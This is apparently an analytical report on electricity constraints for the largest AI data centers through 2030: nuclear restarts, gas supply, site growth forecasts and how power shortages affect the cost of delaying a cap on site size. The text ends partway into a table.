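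The rights would cover about 95% of the 803 MW that PJM expects to count as capacity at Crane, if they are worth as much there as at Eddystone. That isn't certain, because the two plants connect to the grid in different places. PJM told FERC that it hadn't reviewed Constellation's analysis and that it would decide based on its own studies.

Crane's start date depends on the reactor, but the date when its full output counts as firm may depend on the grid. The 2027 start leaves little room for delay. Constellation and the NRC expect the approvals around May 2027, and Constellation will load fuel after June. Palisades was still in cold shutdown three months after it began loading fuel. If Crane loads fuel in July and takes four months to reach the grid, it will start in November, and a delay like the one at Palisades would push it into 2028 or 2029.

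### What the contracts deliver

The three reactors have a combined capacity of 2,255 MW. A campus with 2,000 MW of IT power needs about 2,600 MW for the whole facility at a PUE of 1.3, so the reactors could supply 87% of that. Each reactor also shuts down for about a month roughly every two years to refuel. With Crane off, the other two could supply 55% of the power the campus needs.

The reactors are in three states, and their contracts don't combine their output at one site. Palisades will sell its power to two Midwestern cooperatives, which the Agriculture Department is subsidizing with $1.3 billion, according to The Nation's *Is America Headed Toward A New “Nuclear Golden Age”?* No AI company is known to have a claim on that power.

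Microsoft will buy all of Crane's output for 20 years for its data centers across PJM's region, rather than for a single campus. Under such a contract, the plant feeds the shared grid and Microsoft's data centers draw from it elsewhere, through their own connections. Microsoft's vice president for energy, Bobby Hollis, said the deal would bring electricity "back to the PJM power grid" (Constellation's *Central Pennsylvania Rallies in Support of the Crane Clean Energy Center*). A new Microsoft campus in the region would still need its own substation, transformers and any new lines it required.

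The contract can still help that campus indirectly by adding firm capacity to the region. But Crane's 803 MW is less than an eighth of the 6,831 MW shortfall in PJM's last auction. If the government eventually lets the two old Eddystone units close, the region would lose 760 MW that it can call on now, and Crane would mostly replace that capacity instead of supplying new campuses.

Of the restarts, Duane Arnold comes closest to powering a particular site. Iowa Public Radio's *U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9 billion to help restart Duane Arnold* (2026) reports that Google will buy most of the plant's output and plans a data center nearby, while a local cooperative will take about 50 MW. Even if Google used the other 565 MW at that one data center, it would support only about 470 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2, less than half of what New Carlisle has today. Engadget's *US regulator approves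 $1.9 billion loan* gives 2029 as the target for the restart, so a delay like the one at Palisades could push it past 2030.

Owners can also get more power from running reactors by upgrading turbines and other equipment. Constellation will add 890 MW this way at 11 reactors under a contract with Google, according to *Google, Constellation Nuclear Deal Adds Capacity to Mid-Atlantic Grid* (Krishnan, 2026). The first of this power could arrive in 2028, again on PJM's shared grid. The partnership also covers 2,700 MW from existing plants, which adds no capacity.

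Amazon's new 690 MW contract with Constellation supports an expansion of only 190 MW at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, due between 2030 and 2032 (Asianet Newsable's *Constellation Energy Raises 2026 Earnings Outlook After Q3 Beat*). Headlines about nuclear deals therefore overstate the new supply, because much of the power already goes to other users.

### Building beside a running reactor

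A campus next to a working nuclear plant is the main exception. It can take power directly from the plant, or through a short connection to lines that already carry the plant's full output. The best-known example is Amazon's campus beside the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, whose two reactors produce about 2.5 GW. Talen Energy, which owns most of the plant, has 2.2 GW of nuclear capacity according to its *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement*.

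In March 2024 Amazon bought the campus from Talen for $650 million and planned to draw up to 960 MW directly from the plant. PJM asked FERC to approve an amended agreement that would raise the directly supplied load from 300 MW to 480 MW. The utility companies Exelon and AEP objected, arguing that the campus would still rely on the grid for backup and stability but avoid its share of the cost, and that this could shift up to $140 million a year to other customers. Talen replied that the campus wouldn't use the transmission grid and so shouldn't pay for it.

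FERC rejected the amendment in November 2024 by two votes to one, because PJM hadn't shown why this campus needed special terms. It upheld the decision in April 2025. The ruling left developers unsure what they would have to pay to put campuses beside reactors, though it didn't ban them from doing so. FERC's December 2025 order on campuses beside power plants gave them clearer options.

In June 2025, before that order, Amazon and Talen agreed on a larger supply of up to 1,920 MW, delivered through the grid, with Amazon paying the usual transmission charges. If Amazon used all of it beside the plant, the site could run about 1,600 MW of IT equipment at a PUE of 1.2, more than any site has today. But under the contract, the supply need not reach the full amount until 2032, and Amazon may use some of the power elsewhere in Pennsylvania.

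The arrangement also adds no new generation to the region. When one reactor stops to refuel, the other can supply only about 1,250 MW, so a campus using 1,920 MW would need another 670 MW from the grid or its own generators.

### New small reactors and the largest site

Companies are also ordering small modular reactors, which developers hope to build mostly in factories. Few have target dates before 2031. Kairos Power plans a 50 MW plant in Tennessee for 2030, with Google as a customer. TerraPower has aimed to finish a 345 MW reactor in Wyoming around the same time. Amazon has backed X-energy's project in Washington state, which would start with 320 MW in the 2030s.

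Even if Kairos and TerraPower both met their dates, their combined 395 MW would support only about 300 MW of IT power, split between two sites. First-of-a-kind reactors often open years late, so counting on either before 2030 would be unwise.

Nuclear power is therefore unlikely to make the largest site much bigger before 2030. CSIS found no fourth closed reactor that could be restarted, so companies can't buy more restarts even though the price is attractive. Crane's restart costs $1.6 billion, or about $1,900 per kilowatt, which is roughly the cost of piston engines, and it needs no gas.

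A campus beside a running plant could grow larger, but matching Fairwater Wisconsin's planned size would still be hard because it would take about 2.9 GW, more than Susquehanna produces. Only a few American nuclear plants produce more than that, and utilities already depend on them to supply other customers.

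## How large the biggest site can be by 2030

Little new nuclear power is due before 2030, so the largest site can grow only as fast as its owner can bring other power, mostly from gas, to one place. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, found that the computing capacity of the largest AI site had doubled about every seven months since August 2024, but expected growth to pause, with no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

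### The record and the sites due to break it

In August 2024 Google's campus at Papillion, Nebraska, held the record with 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 had 1,475,000 at the end of November 2026, which works out to a doubling every six and a half months. The record for IT power rose from 237 MW to 1,246 MW over the same period, doubling about every 12 months. In September Epoch AI had estimated the doubling time for power at ten months.

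The table combines Epoch AI's latest figures for running sites with the planned sizes from Epoch AI's early November ranking.

| Site | Main users | IT power in November 2026 | Planned IT power | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW | February 2027 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | March 2028 |
| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 824 MW | Complete |
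| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft, OpenAI | 369 MW | 2,263 MW | May 2028 |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | OpenAI | None | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | None | 1,632 MW | 2028 |

The entry for Project Jupiter is the least certain. The output cap its developers proposed would support only 1.1 to 1.3 GW of IT power. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, pushed their forecast for the site's first power back to 2029 because New Mexico refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land and federal regulators began a full review. The pipeline is now due in February 2027, so 2029 may be too pessimistic, but the power plant still has no air permit.

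The ranking also depends on what counts as one site. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) describes a SemiAnalysis ranking that put Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus first and New Carlisle only fourth. SemiAnalysis counts campuses as one AI supercomputer if fast networks link them and they can train a model together. Epoch AI lists Google's New Albany and Columbus sites separately, at 453 MW and 303 MW. Together they would have 756 MW, more than Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, which is fourth on Epoch's list.

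Abilene raises the same problem. After Oracle and OpenAI dropped their plan to expand the campus, Microsoft took on an expansion there with the same developer, Crusoe. Epoch AI's June schedule lists it as a separate site with 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2027. If the two counted as one site under a cap, Abilene would have about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, well above Colossus 2 today. So the power delay that may have discouraged OpenAI hasn't stopped the location from growing.

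### How last year's forecast turned out

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. The current rankings use IT power instead. Only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have reached 1 GW by that measure, each about nine months after its forecast date.

Dividing 1,000 MW of facility power by a site's assumed peak PUE converts it to IT power, so the two measures can be compared. At Epoch AI's default values, a site owned by one of the cloud giants reaches 1 GW of facility power at 833 MW of IT power (1,000 ÷ 1.2), and a site with any other owner reaches it at 714 MW (1,000 ÷ 1.4).

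| Site | Forecast date | IT power needed | IT power recorded in 2026 | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | 833 MW | 626 MW in February, 910 MW in March | 1–2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February | 714 MW | 490 MW in April, 946 MW in June | 2–4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March | 833 MW | 636 MW from June | Not reached after 8 months |
| Prometheus | May | 833 MW | 676 MW in November | Not reached after 6 months |
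| Abilene | July | 714 MW | 421 MW in May, 824 MW in November | Up to 4 months |

Three of the five sites had passed 1 GW of facility power by November, all within about four months of the forecast. Abilene's 824 MW of IT power corresponds to 1,154 MW for the whole facility, close to its reported peak load of 1.2 GW. The exact dates are uncertain because analysts have only occasional satellite images. Epoch AI also dates each milestone to the earliest point a site should have reached it, so its forecasts are more likely to be early than late.

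Fairwater Atlanta, a borderline case in the forecast, was probably never going to reach 1 GW. The site roughly doubled to 636 MW of IT power in June, three months after the forecast date, which is only 763 MW for the whole facility at a PUE of 1.2. The forecast schedule was a little optimistic, but most of the error seems to come from overestimating the site's size.

Prometheus is a clearer case of delay. In September, Epoch AI expected the site to have 716 MW at the start of October and 785 MW by the end of the month, but it still had only 676 MW in late November. Late power is a plausible cause. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta designed the Ohio campus never to connect to PJM's grid, so it can't power new buildings until its own gas plants are ready. Late chips or construction could also explain the delay.

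Construction seems to have limited Colossus 2 before power supply did. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the site had 239 MW of IT power in October 2025, when the turbines in Mississippi looked connected. It had the same amount in mid-January, when Elon Musk called it the first gigawatt training cluster. At a PUE of 1.4, the whole facility would need 335 MW, and xAI had installed at least 495 MW of turbines by then. Workers had spent the winter adding cooling equipment.

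By summer the site had no spare power, so any further growth depended on finding more. The 946 MW recorded in June needs a total supply of 1,324 MW at the same PUE, about as much as all 69 temporary turbines could produce at full output in July.

The causes of the delays at New Carlisle and Abilene are less clear. The winter cooling outage may have caused part of Abilene's delay. New Carlisle's delay is too short to need much explanation.

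The forecast was more accurate on computing capacity. It had Colossus 2 as the largest site in 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and the site now has slightly more. For later years, the record is mixed. The first part of Fairwater Wisconsin opened in April instead of March, but the site's completion date has moved from September 2027 to May 2028. Hyperion's first phase is still due in January 2028.

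### The dispute over canceled capacity

News reports in the spring of 2026 suggested much worse delays. On April 1 Bloomberg published figures from the research firm Sightline Climate showing that developers planned to open about 12 GW of American data centers in 2026, but that only about 5 GW was under construction. Within days, other outlets turned this into a claim that half of the year's capacity had been canceled. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) made the milder claim that up to half might be delayed or canceled. Gardizy's *Why Data Centers Are Falling Behind Schedule; Jensen Huang's Power Summit* reported that executives and investors expected delays to be a defining theme of the year.

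Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the figure for capacity under construction is far too low. By their satellite count, the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. They think Sightline mostly counted big public announcements, many from developers with no customer, permit or equipment. One company announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. Canceling a project like that does not reduce the capacity that will open in 2026.

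They also report that in six months SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for the cloud giants' own sites and less than 5% for sites that other companies build and lease out. The forecast was therefore stable, but the year was only half over, so this doesn't show that it was right. Epoch AI's independent records are consistent with the forecast for the largest sites, which were mostly months late but kept growing.

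Knuhtsen and colleagues describe several delays that had little to do with electricity. At a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius, the developer promised the first 50 MW in four months and took ten or eleven. Equipment arrived late, and installing the cooling and electrical systems then took longer than planned. Core Scientific, a data center operator, promised the cloud company CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025. When it fell behind, it blamed permits, weather and design changes made to accommodate Nvidia's new chips. Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, had 67 MW at the end of 2025 and 262 MW by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's records.

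Project Jupiter is their main example of a well-funded campus that lacks power. It also faces local opposition, among other problems. They argue that such opposition rarely stops a large project that already has funding, but adds months to permits, hearings and rights-of-way.

### How fast the planned sites would grow

The planned sites imply slower growth than in the past two years. The doubling time is:

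Doubling time = months elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln(final size ÷ starting size)

New Carlisle had 1,037 MW in early November 2026, and Fairwater Wisconsin should have 2,263 MW about 18 months later. At that rate, the largest site's power would double every 16 months. Measured from Colossus 2's 1,246 MW at the end of November, the doubling time would be 20 months. Computing capacity would grow faster because the chips will be newer. It would rise from 1.475 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 to 4.5 million at Fairwater Wisconsin, doubling about every 11 months. If the seven-month trend continued instead, the largest site would have about 8 million H100-equivalents by then.

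Part of this slowdown arises because Epoch AI includes a planned site only after construction has started. A large campus can reach 1 GW within a few years, so the largest site of 2030 may not be on the list yet. A site can also grow quickly once its owner has power and chips. Colossus 2 added about 1,000 MW of IT power between mid-January and the end of November 2026.

But the old trend can't continue until 2030. If the largest site's IT power kept doubling every ten months from 1,246 MW, it would reach 37 GW at the end of 2030. With a PUE of 1.3 and 20% spare capacity, the site would need 58 GW of generators, about as much as GE Vernova plans to make in 2029 and 2030 combined.

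### Three cases for 2030

The three cases below start from the planned sites and differ in how much power one owner can add after 2028. The figures are for the end of each year.

- **Low case:** No owner gets much more power for one site than current plans provide, and the planned sites open eight months late, as Fairwater Wisconsin is now due to do. Companies put their extra chips elsewhere.
- **Middle case:** The owner of the largest site combines grid power with its own gas plant and adds about 0.48 GW of IT power a year after May 2028. New Carlisle grew at that rate between June 2025 and October 2026.
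- **High case:** One owner gets a complete multi-gigawatt gas plant, with its permits and pipeline, and adds 1 GW of IT power a year after May 2028. That is slightly slower than Colossus 2 grew in 2026.

| Case | IT power, 2028 | IT power, 2029 | IT power, 2030 | Facility power, 2030 | Generators needed if off-grid, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.9 GW | 2.3 GW | 2.3 GW | 2.9 GW | 3.5 GW |
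| Middle | 2.6 GW | 3.0 GW | 3.5 GW | 4.6 GW | 5.5 GW |
| High | 2.9 GW | 3.9 GW | 4.9 GW | 6.4 GW | 7.6 GW |

The middle case, in which the largest site has 3 to 4 GW of IT power, seems the most likely. There are enough turbines for one rich buyer, and delays at the largest sites have so far been much shorter than the four years left until the end of 2030. But nobody has yet run a site of even 2 GW, and an owner would have to get several gigawatts of generators, a firm gas supply and the permits for all of it in the same place.

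Colossus 2 shows how the low case could happen. It needs roughly 1.5 to 1.7 GW of facility power now and would need 1.8 to 2.1 GW at its planned size. The permanent plant that Mississippi approved has only 1.2 GW of capacity, and SpaceXAI has agreed to remove the temporary turbines. The company could fill the gap with grid power or with the mobile generators SpaceX bought with APR Energy, but relying on the generators would use much of that fleet just to finish the current plan. Other owners may decide that a second site is easier than a larger one.

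The high case needs slightly less generating capacity than the nearly 8 GW SoftBank has ordered for its Ohio site. Amazon's planned 7.5 GW gas plant in Texas would almost be enough. Both projects have rich owners, but if the last of SoftBank's turbines arrived at the end of 2029, some might not be running by the end of 2030. Developers may also supply part of the power to customers elsewhere.

Money is unlikely to rule out the high case. A site with 4.9 GW of IT power would cost about $190 billion at Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. That is a little over a quarter of the nearly $700 billion that TechInsights says the cloud giants are investing in data centers in 2026, and the owner could spread the cost over several years.

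The cases differ more in computing capacity than in power, and capacity also depends on whether the owner replaces old chips. Suppose chips' computation per watt keeps rising 40% a year after Fairwater Wisconsin is complete.

| Case | H100-equivalents in 2030 if the owner keeps the old chips | H100-equivalents in 2030 if the owner replaces them all |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.5 million | 11 million |
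| Middle | 9 million | 17 million |
| High | 13 million | 24 million |

Replacing all the chips and servers at a site the size of Fairwater Wisconsin would cost about $60 billion at Epoch AI's 2025 prices. A low-case site with all-new chips would have more computing capacity than a middle-case site that kept its old ones.

### Earlier predictions of 5 and 9 GW

The high case is still far below a well-known extrapolation from April 2025. Pilz and colleagues studied more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that the power needs of the leading ones doubled every year. If that continued, the largest in 2030 would need 9 GW and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a Human Progress summary.

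So far, the largest site has grown faster than an extrapolation that doubles every year and reaches 9 GW at the start of 2030. The extrapolation gives about 1.06 GW at the end of November 2026, and Colossus 2 already has more than that in IT power alone. It gives about 2.9 GW in May 2028, when Fairwater Wisconsin should need 2.7 to 3.2 GW for the whole facility. The extrapolation therefore looks reasonable until 2028, but keeping up with it after that would be difficult. Adding another 6 GW at one site in under two years would take about 7 GW of extra generators, including spares, on top of the grid capacity or generators already serving the site.

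Announcements of 5 GW campuses are common but deserve little weight by themselves. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that many leading developers are planning off-grid sites of at least that size in Texas, but they consider only a few of the announced campuses real. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project much less risky once its developer has at least two of three things: land, a definite source of power, and permits. Orders for equipment with long delivery times are another good sign, because they require deposits.

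Developers also rarely say whether 5 GW means IT power, facility power or nameplate capacity. A site with 5 GW of generators, 20% spare capacity and a PUE of 1.3 could accurately be described as 5 GW but run only 3.2 GW of computing, slightly less than in the middle case.

### Sites outside the United States

The largest sites abroad are much smaller than Colossus 2. In Epoch AI's September schedule, a campus in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, was due to have 473 MW of IT power in October 2026, a little over a third of what Colossus 2 has now. The first 300 MW of Saudi Arabia's planned 1.5 GW campus at Neom isn't due to open until 2028, and Epoch AI lists the whole project for 2031.

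The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious foreign project. Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI, was due to open with 200 MW in December 2026. Epoch AI's June schedule puts it at 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. With chips as efficient as those planned for Fairwater Wisconsin, that much computing capacity would need about 1 GW of IT power. The wider campus is supposed to reach 5 GW, but there is no reliable date for that.

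Chip imports may limit the Emirati site before power does. The UAE can use its own gas, and its government supports the project. But G42 needs US permission to import advanced American chips, so Washington can slow the site down even if the power plants are ready. If Washington approved enough chips, the site could reach the middle case without joining an American grid queue. A cap that applied only in the United States would then give companies a reason to build in the UAE.

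In China, the shortage of chips is more severe. The three largest Chinese sites in Epoch AI's data each have about 170 to 220 MW, although visitors report that Chinese developers take their power supply for granted. Huawei's Horinger campus had 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity when Epoch AI published its study of the campus in early November. Colossus 2 has since grown, and the share has fallen to about 5.5%.

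Huawei can't make enough chips partly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But by then Nvidia's chips will do nine times as much computation per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from nearly three times now. The chips Huawei makes would therefore have about 1% of the total computing power of Nvidia's (1 ÷ (11 × 9)). Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, that share would reach only about 11%.

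American exports could change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, warned that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would let China build some of the largest AI sites in the world. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so three million would equal two sites the size of Colossus 2. For now, conflicting American and Chinese rules block most such sales. Tom's Hardware reports that American regulators require Chinese buyers to use H200s inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

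To match Colossus 2 with Huawei's present chips, China would need 18 times as many chips as Horinger has and about 3.1 GW of IT power. China might be able to supply the electricity sooner than the chips.

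## What power limits do to the cost of delaying a cap

The largest AI site will probably have 3 to 4 GW of IT power by the end of 2030, roughly three times what Colossus 2 has now. How much governments would lose by waiting to cap site size depends on how low they would set the cap, and published proposals give little guidance on that.

### What published proposals would limit

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers believe that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that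 AI chips perform. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². This would prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

To enforce this, countries would have to keep any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents at a declared site open to inspectors. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a smaller hidden cluster would be too slow to break the ban. Sixteen H100-equivalents need about 20 kilowatts at New Carlisle's ratio of power to computing, or one fifty-thousandth of a gigawatt.

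The treaty's articles on training and chips don't limit the size or power of a declared site. They might lead to bigger sites, because the coalition could order a country to move its chips into fewer places, where inspectors can watch them all. A site cap also couldn't replace the training limit. If Colossus 2's chips ran at 40% of the peak speed that the treaty assumes for an H100, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in about half an hour. A 100 MW site with the same chips would take about six hours.

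An older draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also limits computing power, not the electricity a site uses. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a limit in gigawatts, but for all the new data centers that the United States and China build, and it doesn't give a number. It also proposes that both countries declare every site above a gigawatt and open it to inspection, as they do with nuclear facilities.

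Senator Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, does set a threshold for the power of a single site. It covers any site with more than 20 MW that has liquid cooling or very dense server racks, and any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale". Nobody could build or upgrade such a site until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and electricity bills. The stated aim is to slow AI development so that democracy can catch up (Office of Sen. Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Rep. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Neither chamber is likely to pass it, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

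The Senate bill uses 20 MW to define which sites the freeze covers, not as a maximum. Colossus 2 could keep its 1,246 MW, but SpaceXAI couldn't add to it. Because the freeze covers upgrades, it would probably also stop owners from replacing their chips with better ones, which an ordinary cap in megawatts would allow.

None of these proposals sets a maximum power for one site, though others may. The caps of 100 MW, 1 GW and 5 GW discussed below are therefore only examples.

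### The argument for waiting

Electricity shortages suggest a simple argument for putting off a cap:

1. The faster the largest site grows, the more a delay costs.
2. Electricity shortages slow that growth.
3. A later cap therefore costs little more than an early one.

Nobody appears to have published the full argument that power limits let governments delay a cap, though several writers have made parts of it. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin says that large AI campuses grow faster than grid upgrades or government approvals. The blogger daveshap, in *Why AI is slowing down in 2026*, argues that physical constraints hold AI back far more than safety debates or regulation do, but he doesn't conclude that governments can wait. Another blogger, felipecalerof, warns against pausing too early in *How should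 you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, but his reason is unrelated to electricity. He thinks an early pause might leave no more time, or even less, in the period when society most needs it.

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, so governments should stop well short of that point. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which requires more intrusive inspections. During a delay, chips also spread to more places, and states may build secret facilities. Of these problems, only the spread of chips depends much on how fast companies build, and it depends more on the number of sites than on the size of the largest. A delay could therefore be harmful even if the largest site stopped growing.

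### How much a delay adds

If the largest site keeps doubling at a steady rate, its size when a delayed cap starts is:

Size at the later start = size at the earlier start × 2^(D/T)

D is the delay and T is the doubling time, both in months. The table applies the formula to four estimates of T.

| Basis | Doubling time | 6-month delay | 12-month delay | 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, past trend | 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 10.8 times |
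| Computing capacity, scheduled from July 2026 to January 2028 | 10.3 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 5.0 times |
| IT power, August 2024 to November 2026 | 12 months | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 4.0 times |
| IT power, planned sites | 16 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |

The 10.3-month doubling time comes from Epoch AI's June 2026 schedule, in which the largest site grows from 1.1 million to 3.7 million H100-equivalents in 18 months.

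With slower growth, a 12-month delay multiplies the largest site's computing by 2.2 instead of 3.3, and its power by 1.7 instead of 2.0. The 3.3 in the first row is not comparable with the 1.7 in the last, because one measures computing and the other power. A year's delay would add only 10% if the largest site took more than seven years to double. Nothing in the construction plans suggests growth that slow.

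These comparisons also overstate the effect of electricity shortages, because part of the apparent slowdown comes from Epoch AI leaving out sites whose construction hasn't started. Epoch AI expects the largest site to return to the past trend in late 2027 or early 2028. The trend line gives about 5.3 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, so a site with 3.7 million would be only about four months behind. The trend is uncertain. When Epoch AI randomly varied its estimates within their likely errors 1,000 times, 90% of the resulting growth rates were between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

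Anthropic has also disputed that regulation and construction problems make the build-out impossible. It said in 2025 that the American AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and that the government could remove these obstacles without new laws. Anthropic wanted the government to speed up construction, so it had a reason to present the obstacles as solvable. The 50 GW figure also covers the whole industry, which can grow quickly even when the largest site doesn't.

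### Caps at 100 MW, 1 GW and 5 GW

The largest site passed 100 MW before August 2024. Epoch AI's schedule has at least 19 sites reaching 200,000 H100-equivalents by the end of October 2026, and at least 32 by January 2028. A site that size needs about 160 MW at Abilene's ratio of power to computing capacity. Electricity shortages do little to slow this growth, because a developer can run a 100 MW site on about 35 engines like those at Shackelford.

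A 100 MW cap would require governments to make many owners switch off or move chips. Scher and colleagues point to precedents for setting limits below what countries already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 led the major powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. Unlike those weapons, AI sites mostly belong to companies, which might be entitled to compensation. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, cutting Colossus 2 to 100 MW would idle equipment that cost about $50 billion, and each new site above 100 MW would increase the total cost of imposing the cap.

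Two sites, New Carlisle and Colossus 2, already exceed 1 GW of IT power, by a combined 283 MW. If the five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's November ranking are all completed by the end of 2028, together they will exceed a 1 GW cap by about 4,100 MW, or roughly 3,500 MW if Project Jupiter reaches only 1.2 GW. The amount that owners would have to switch off would grow more than tenfold in about two years. The formula doesn't account for this growth because it covers only the largest site. At the same price per gigawatt, owners would have paid $12 billion for the equipment above the cap today, and $150 to $180 billion for the equipment above it at the end of 2028.

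If electricity shortages made every planned site eight months late, most of their equipment would still be running by the end of 2029. For a 1 GW cap, the shortages delay the problem by months.

They could delay it by years for a cap of 5 GW. If the largest site's power kept doubling every 12 months, it would reach 5 GW of IT power around the end of 2028. In the high case for 2030 it would instead get there in early 2031, and in the middle case in early 2034. The date also depends on what the cap counts:

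| What the 5 GW cap counts | IT power allowed | Reached in the high case | Reached in the middle case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity of an off-grid site | 3.2 GW | Spring 2029 | Spring 2030 |
| Facility power | 3.8 GW | End of 2029 | Autumn 2031 |
| IT power | 5.0 GW | Early 2031 | Early 2034 |

These dates assume a PUE of 1.3 and 20% spare generating capacity. A site with 5 GW of IT power would also be exceptional among current plans. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) adds up companies' disclosed expansion plans and gets 48.5 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2030, about a tenth of which would be at this one site. The four largest campuses in that forecast include Fermi's in Texas, which still has no tenant.

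Governments could therefore delay a cap of 5 GW of IT power for several years before any site exceeded it. But because of the same shortage, adopting the cap now would cause little disruption, since no company would have to switch anything off. The main objections would come from companies with very large plans, such as SoftBank in Ohio.

### What the formula leaves out

Chips improve even when a site gets no more power. In Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 had about 1,160 H100-equivalents per megawatt at 946 MW, and Meta's Hyperion campus should have about 2,270. A cap of 1 GW would allow nearly twice as much computing with Hyperion's chips as with Colossus 2's. Computing per watt has been rising by roughly 40% a year.

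Training methods improve as well. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. If training methods and chips both keep improving at these rates, a site would need 3 × 1.4, or 4.2, times less power after a year to train an equally capable model in the same time. If a 1,000 MW cap were delayed by a year, it would have to be lowered to about 240 MW to hold AI to the same level. The largest site would also have grown by then, so its owner would have to switch off more.

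In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue against banning new data centers in the United States. They wrote it for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI. They think companies that couldn't build would spend the money on better algorithms and run stronger models at existing sites, or build abroad. To show how much training methods have improved, they cite an estimate that training a model equal to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, now costs $73 instead of about $43,000. That comparison overstates the progress in algorithms, because part of the drop comes from cheaper computing. But their reasoning also applies to a power shortage, which gives companies the same incentive to get more from the chips they have.

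When one site is full, companies can send chips to another, as OpenAI did when it dropped the Abilene expansion. The formula doesn't count those chips. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, so most chips were at sites it doesn't track. A company can also train one model across several campuses. Epoch AI says that this is uncommon, but that companies have done it on a smaller scale than the largest training runs.

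Some proposals would count linked campuses together. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if a network lets them work on the same task. The Senate bill covers "otherwise connected sites" under common ownership or control. A cap defined this way would be harder to avoid, but electricity shortages would also do less to delay when companies reach it. A company that can't get 5 GW in one place may be able to get 1 GW in each of five, and the linked group would reach the cap years before any single campus.

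The most lasting harm from a delay may come from the models that companies train before the cap starts. Colossus 2's present chips, again at 40% of peak speed, could perform about 4.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, which is 4,500 times the limit in the MIRI draft. In a one-year delay, the owner could complete four training runs of that size, even if the site never grew. A cap on site size doesn't remove a model that already exists. The model's owner can copy it to any number of smaller sites, and if the owner has published it, governments can't realistically stop people from using it.

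### Why waiting may cost more after 2027

The formula assumes steady growth, but the largest sites grow in steps. Colossus 2 is expected to reach its planned 1,531 MW in February 2027, and no site is due to be much larger for several months after that. The table shows how much IT power the largest site would add during each year of delay in the three cases for 2030, assuming it has 1,531 MW at the end of 2027.

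| Governments postpone the cap | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
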